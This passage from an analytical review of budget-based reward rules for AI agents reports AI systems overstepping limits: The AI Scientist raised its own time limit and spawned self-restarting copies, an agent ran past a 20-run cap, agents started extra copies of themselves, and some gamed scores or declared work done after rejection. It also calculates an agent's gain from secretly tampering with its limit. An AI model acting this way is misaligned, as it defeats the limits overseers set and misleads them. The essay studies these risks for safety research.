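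The order of the best four rules means little, because they lie within a point of one another and the team trained most of them only once per setting. For the larger model with step budgets, the team repeated training for two rules with two more random seeds. The three runs with the adapted *DAPO* penalty differed by about ten points at intermediate budgets, and the three with the levelling-off penalty differed by a few points. The two rules kept the same order at all but the loosest budgets. Gaps of four points or more, averaged over eight settings, are harder to attribute to chance, but the study gives no confidence intervals for them.

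### Why the rules gave different results

Cutting a run off at the budget and letting it finish for no reward both reward only successes within the budget, but they train on different steps. Suppose the budget is 15 steps and an agent would take 24 to finish. With the cutoff, the update uses only the first 15 steps. Without it, the update uses all 24, and if another run in the group succeeded within the budget, it makes the last nine steps less likely too. An agent that is always cut off never trains on what to do after the budget runs out, and it stays within the budget during training only because the cutoff forces it to.

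This doesn't fully explain why the cutoff also led to fewer successes within the budget. Steps beyond the budget can't count toward that measure, so training on them must change what the agent does earlier. This is plausible because an update that discourages another look through the documentation at step 20 probably discourages it at step 12 too.

The software may also have contributed, because it limits pieces of runs with negative advantages to a quarter of each batch. The late steps of an overrun therefore displace some early steps of failed runs, and those early steps were often sensible. The study tested neither explanation. Cutting runs off also takes less compute, and the comparison held the number of updates equal, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute might see a smaller gap.

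The −1 rule generally gave the best natural compliance. It ranks a failure within the budget above any overrun, so the agent should continue only if it is more likely to succeed in time than to overrun. Suppose that continuing gives a 40% chance of solving the task in time, a 50% chance of overrunning and a 10% chance of failing within the budget. The average reward for continuing is then $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, while the reward for giving up is 0. If overruns receive zero instead of −1, the average for continuing rises to 0.4. The −1 rule therefore produces compliance, but also failures on tasks that the agent could have solved. The mean shortfall was 6.00 points under the −1 rule and 3.33 under zero reward, which is consistent with this.

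The combined penalty adjusts the cost of overrunning to how often the agent does it. Let $c$ be spending divided by the budget $b$, and let $R$ be 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$r = R - \Lambda_b\,\mathbf{1}[c>1] - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\{\max(c-1,\,0),\,1\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c>1]$ is 1 for an overrun and 0 otherwise. The price $\Lambda_b$ starts at zero, and each budget has its own. For the larger model, each update changes it by

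$$0.06\,(\hat p_b - 0.05)$$

where $\hat p_b$ is the share of runs in the batch that exceeded that budget. If half of them did, the price rises by 0.027. It falls when fewer than 5% overrun, and it can't leave the range from 0 to 0.5.

The size penalty matters when every run in a group fails and exceeds the budget. The learned penalty is then the same for all eight runs and cancels out of the advantages, but the size penalty still gives a run at 120% of the budget a higher reward than one at 180%, so the agent can learn to come closer. This may be why the learned penalty did much worse alone, with a mean shortfall of 7.46 points. It can't be the whole reason, because zero reward gives no signal in such groups either, yet that method came second. The learned penalty also has almost no effect in the early updates, because it starts at zero.

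The result for the adapted *DAPO* penalty is weak evidence about *DAPO* itself. The original deduction reaches its maximum at the cap, but the adapted one starts only at the budget and reaches its maximum at twice the budget. The team also halved the deduction, because success and failure differ by one point in its reward and by two in *DAPO*'s. A run that solves its task but goes 10% over budget therefore earns 0.95, even though it doesn't count as a success within the budget. An agent that maximizes this reward should overrun by 10% whenever that raises its chance of success by more than five percentage points. For the 9B model's three largest step budgets, twice the budget also exceeds the 40-step limit on every run, so no run could incur the full deduction.

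Where a charge begins seems to matter a great deal at a rate as weak as 0.05 points for each tenth of the budget. In the table, the charge from the first action and the adapted *DAPO* penalty both rise at this rate, but the mean shortfall is 3.75 points with the first and 14.01 with the second. An agent has little reason to leave a margin if it loses almost no points for small overruns and none for spending below the budget. A charge from the first action favours lower spending at every level, so more runs probably end below the limit.

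### Stopping when the work is done

Under eight of the ten rules, a success with one step left earns the same reward as a success with ten left. These rules penalize overruns, so an agent's only reason to finish early is to reduce the risk of one. The other two rules apply penalties that begin before the limit, which gives the agent a direct reason to use fewer steps.

Even so, the larger agents used more of their budget on difficult AppWorld tasks than on easy ones. When the budget limited calls to the apps, use depended heavily on difficulty and hardly at all on the size of the budget, as one would expect of an agent that stops when it has finished. When the budget limited steps or tokens, use generally also rose with the size of the budget, most clearly on hard tasks. That can be sensible too, since a larger budget makes another attempt possible.

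The strongest support for this premise comes from mathematics. The *DLER* recipe cut the average length of answers by more than two thirds with little or no loss of accuracy on a single attempt, so most of the omitted text must have been of little use to someone who asks only once.

A model can also stop early for reasons unrelated to whether the work is done. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours and no threshold at which a solution counts as finished. They also ran six of the models with limits as short as 1/128 of the full time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used essentially all of every limit. Claude Fable 5.2 stopped by itself after 82% to 88% of each limit, and Claude Opus 5.5 after 60% to 75%. If the Claude models had stopped because the work was done, the share of the time they used should have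 fallen as the limit grew.

Another experiment changed only the time limit that Opus 5.5 was told it had. When told eight hours instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges, even though most of the eight-hour runs ended within four hours. Under the four-hour limit, Opus often stopped work on the aircraft after about an hour, when it could have produced a better design. This might look like restraint to someone who saw only that it never hit the limit.

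Cole and colleagues don't report how these models were trained, so the result doesn't show that a length rule caused the early stopping. It does show that ending below a limit is poor evidence that a model stops when it should. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which research agents could check their budgets at any time and both runs used less than half the money for model calls. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again.

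In ordinary use, agents may run on without progress more often than they stop before the task is complete. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' reports of agent failures and found the first problem in 15.4% of them and the second in 4.5%. People who post complaints aren't a random sample, and a stuck agent is easier to notice than one that quits early with a plausible result. Still, a length rule at least works against the failure that these users reported more often.

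To stop at the right point, a model must estimate what more work would bring. A length rule sets the penalty for continuing, but it doesn't help the model judge how good its work already is, and current models judge this badly. All fourteen models that Cole and colleagues tested overestimated their scores on hidden test cases, by 21 points on average. A larger penalty for time would make such a model stop sooner, perhaps with even more of its errors undiscovered.

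### Keeping to a limit that nobody enforces

Without suitable training, a stated limit can have very little effect. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-Coder-30B to repair small Python programs and told it that each task had a budget of 1,532 tokens. When nothing enforced the budget, the model used an average of 9,281 tokens per run, about six times the limit, compared with 10,088 when no budget was mentioned. In both conditions, most of the tokens went to runs that never found a repair. With the budget stated, 121 of 544 runs reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, compared with 136 without it.

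Telling the model about the limit didn't help it when the software enforced the limit by ending runs at the budget, either. The model repaired 57.9% of the programs when the prompt announced the limit and 60.7% when the prompt instead contained an unrelated sentence of the same length, a difference that could be chance. The budget also allowed only about two attempts, so the model had little to plan.

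Here the Apple and Oxford result is the strongest evidence for the whole argument. The agents trained for success alone read the same budgets in the same words as the others and often ignored them. The stronger budget rules raised natural compliance at both model sizes and for all kinds of budget. The reward therefore made the difference. (Masking would be a poor choice for this purpose, since it removes much or all of the pressure to finish in time.)

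When the agents exceeded the limit under zero reward or the −1 rule, the average overrun was also comparatively small, even though neither rule penalizes a large overrun more than a small one. This suggests the agents were aiming for the budget and sometimes missing it.

In the compliance test, nothing cut a run off and no reward was at stake, but the agent couldn't tell this from its instructions. They were the same as in training, where overruns had reduced reward. The test therefore can't distinguish a settled habit of keeping to limits from behaviour that depends on signs of a penalty. A prompt saying that the budget is only a guideline might produce quite different results, but the study didn't try one.

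The wording of the instructions may also have affected the results. They included a requirement to stay "strictly within" the budget, a report of the balance after every turn, and advice on how to save. The team didn't test the effect of removing any of these elements, so the results show only the combined effect of the reward and the prompt.

An agent that doesn't receive such reports has to keep track of its own usage. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to several days. Claude Fable 5.1 typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.9, and GPT-6 Astra by a factor of 1.2. If the request is for one hour, a factor of 2.9 means stopping after about 20 minutes or working for nearly three hours. The test counts stopping early as an error, though it wouldn't break a time limit. But an agent that misjudges time this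 badly can't reliably keep to a limit, even if it has learned to avoid overruns.

More capable models aren't necessarily better at predicting their remaining costs. Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how well models performed their tasks and how well they made these predictions. They also found that training can improve the predictions.

Agents may put a goal ahead of a limit even when counting is easy. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) reports that Claude Code, which was told to make at most 20 experimental runs, titled its twentieth plan "Final Comprehensive Approach" and then kept experimenting. This is one anecdote, but miscounting can't explain it, because the agent had numbered the plan itself.

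### New tasks and new resources

The agents in the Apple and Oxford study handled budgets they hadn't trained on. The team trained the 9B model on budgets of 10 to 29 steps and tested it on budgets of 4 to 36, including values between the training budgets. The stronger rules kept their advantage, as they did when the budget limited calls to the apps. For token budgets, the team tested only values within the training range, and for BabyAI it tested no new budgets.

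The advantage also carried over to new tasks without further training. One test used 417 harder AppWorld tasks, some with apps that the agents had never used. Another used ASTRA, a set of 3,116 personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars, messages and contacts. On ASTRA, budgets ranged from 2 to 14 steps, mostly below any used in training, and the stronger rules still generally gave higher success within the budget and better compliance. The −1 rule was again among the best for compliance.

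ASTRA has new tasks and tools, but the agent still wrote Python code, worked under a step budget, and received the same advice on saving steps. These results support transfer to related work in a familiar format. They don't show that an agent trained on apps would keep to a budget in, say, a long programming project.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, report similar results for agents that answer questions by searching. They first trained the agent with reminders of its remaining budget and a set structure for its reasoning, then removed both and varied the budget. The reward combined accuracy with economy, with more weight on economy for questions that the agent usually answered correctly. They report that the agent also coped with budgets outside the training range. This is useful support because the agent no longer had the structured prompts that guided it in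 the first stage.

The Apple and Oxford team trained a separate agent for each resource and didn't test any of them on a different resource, so nobody knows whether the agent that learned to save steps would also save tokens.

There is some reason to doubt that these rules teach restraint, because a technique that saves one resource can be useless for saving another. Under a step budget, a block of code counts as one step however many calls it contains, and the instructions recommended putting several calls in a block. With a budget of 10 steps, agents trained under three of the rules made about 1.9 calls per step. With 32 steps, they made about 1.5 or 1.6. The agent trained for success alone made about one. Packing calls together saves steps but not calls, so an agent that had learned only this would gain nothing from it under a budget on calls.

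The BabyAI agents learned an equivalent technique. In one run with a budget of seven turns, the agent planned its route with the budget in mind, sent seven moves in one turn, and finished in four turns. Such planning could be the start of a more general skill. To find out, researchers would have to train an agent on several resources and test it on one left out of training. The team's proposed future work includes joint budgets, budgets that change during a task, and costs such as money or waiting time.

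### Leaving the limit alone

An agent can keep to every limit in its tests and still change a limit when it has the chance. The best-known case is The AI Scientist (2024), a system that used language models to carry out machine-learning research, from the idea to the finished paper. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by its developers. The system could edit and run experiment code for up to two hours at a time. When one experiment hit that limit, the system edited the code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script start itself again, which led to endless copies and a crash.

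It isn't clear how far this shows an inclination to evade limits. The developers had allowed the system to modify the code that contained the limit, and a human programmer whose code timed out might also raise the limit without meaning to break a rule. The developers call such attempts easy to spot and patch. The case also isn't evidence about length rules in training, because the account doesn't connect the behaviour to the underlying models' training.

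Later reports address the question more directly but don't answer it. *MISR* (2024) gave agents a task that needed more messages than their limit allowed, and put the limit in a file they could edit. But changing the file was the intended solution, so the test measures whether an agent can raise its own limit, not whether it would do so against instructions.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether an agent would start extra copies of itself to complete a task. In the standard test, it did so in 90% of runs and exceeded three copies in half of the runs. When the instructions set explicit limits on resources, the agent started extra copies in only 20% of runs and never exceeded three, but it often ran out of time and failed the task. When the instructions also threatened a shutdown, it started extra copies in 30% of runs and exceeded three in 20%. The experiment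 compared instructions, so it doesn't show what a penalty in training would have done.

Cole and colleagues searched all 2,912 runs behind their main results for attempts to score without doing the intended work and found them in 38, or 1.3%. Their examples include hiding changes to files and guessing the random seeds of a private test. They don't report separately whether any agent tried to extend its time.

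No known experiment compares length rules on whether they teach restraint. The Apple and Oxford study doesn't test this, because its software kept the budget and the count outside the task. The agent could not raise its own limit, so the training update neither encouraged nor discouraged doing so. Good compliance under those conditions is evidence that the agent stays within its budget, but very little evidence about whether it would tamper with the limit if it could.

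The rewards can give an agent an incentive to raise its own limit if it is able to change that limit during training. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of finishing a task in time and will otherwise overrun. If it secretly doubles the limit and the checker uses the new value, its chance of finishing in time rises to 90%.

| Rule | Best expected reward without tampering | With the limit doubled | Gain from tampering |
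|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward for an overrun | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| −1 for an overrun | 0, by giving up | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The rule that generally gave the best compliance also gives the larger reward for tampering. A penalty that applies from the first token has no threshold to move, so an agent would have to falsify the token count instead. An agent could also move its reasoning to a part of the response that the penalty doesn't count, which requires no access to the limit or the count. These are calculations of what training would reinforce if an agent tampered and nobody noticed. A developer can remove the incentive by keeping the limit out of the agent's reach, or by detecting and punishing changes to it.

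A direct test wouldn't be hard to set up, because the AppWorld agents already work by running Python code. Researchers could put the step limit in a file the agents can edit, tell them not to change it, and count how often agents trained under each rule change it anyway when they are running out of steps.

### The best case for the argument, and what stands against it

A single fixed, unstated cap mostly teaches a model to write shorter answers. Training across many stated budgets is a more promising way to teach restraint, because no single length can earn the reward every time, so the agent has to read the budget and plan accordingly. In the Apple and Oxford study, that behaviour persisted with new budgets, harder tasks and another benchmark, which is more than one would expect from a memorized length. If an agent can learn this for steps, calls and tokens separately, training on all three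 together might produce a skill that carries over to a fourth kind of budget.

The defender can also argue that learning to stay within a budget could reduce tampering, even if the training doesn't cover tampering. An agent that plans to finish within its budget will rarely reach the point where a larger budget would help. The AI Scientist changed its time limit after an experiment had hit it, and would have had no reason to do so if it had planned a shorter experiment.

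That argument is reasonable, but it depends on nearly complete compliance. No method in the Apple and Oxford study kept to every budget in every setting, and the team says that anyone who needs a strict limit must still enforce one. Agents also use more of their budget on harder tasks, so the remaining overruns probably occur most often on hard tasks, where a larger budget is worth most to them.

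The premises can also conflict, most clearly under the −1 rule. This rule improves compliance the most, but it rewards giving up on tasks that the agent might have solved, which is a poor way to teach it when work is done. It also increases what the agent gains by changing the limit. A length penalty that starts at the first token discourages useless work more, but its strength has to suit the task, and the agent can't learn from it where a particular user's limit lies. A developer who chooses a rule for one kind of restraint may get less of another, and would have to test for each separately.
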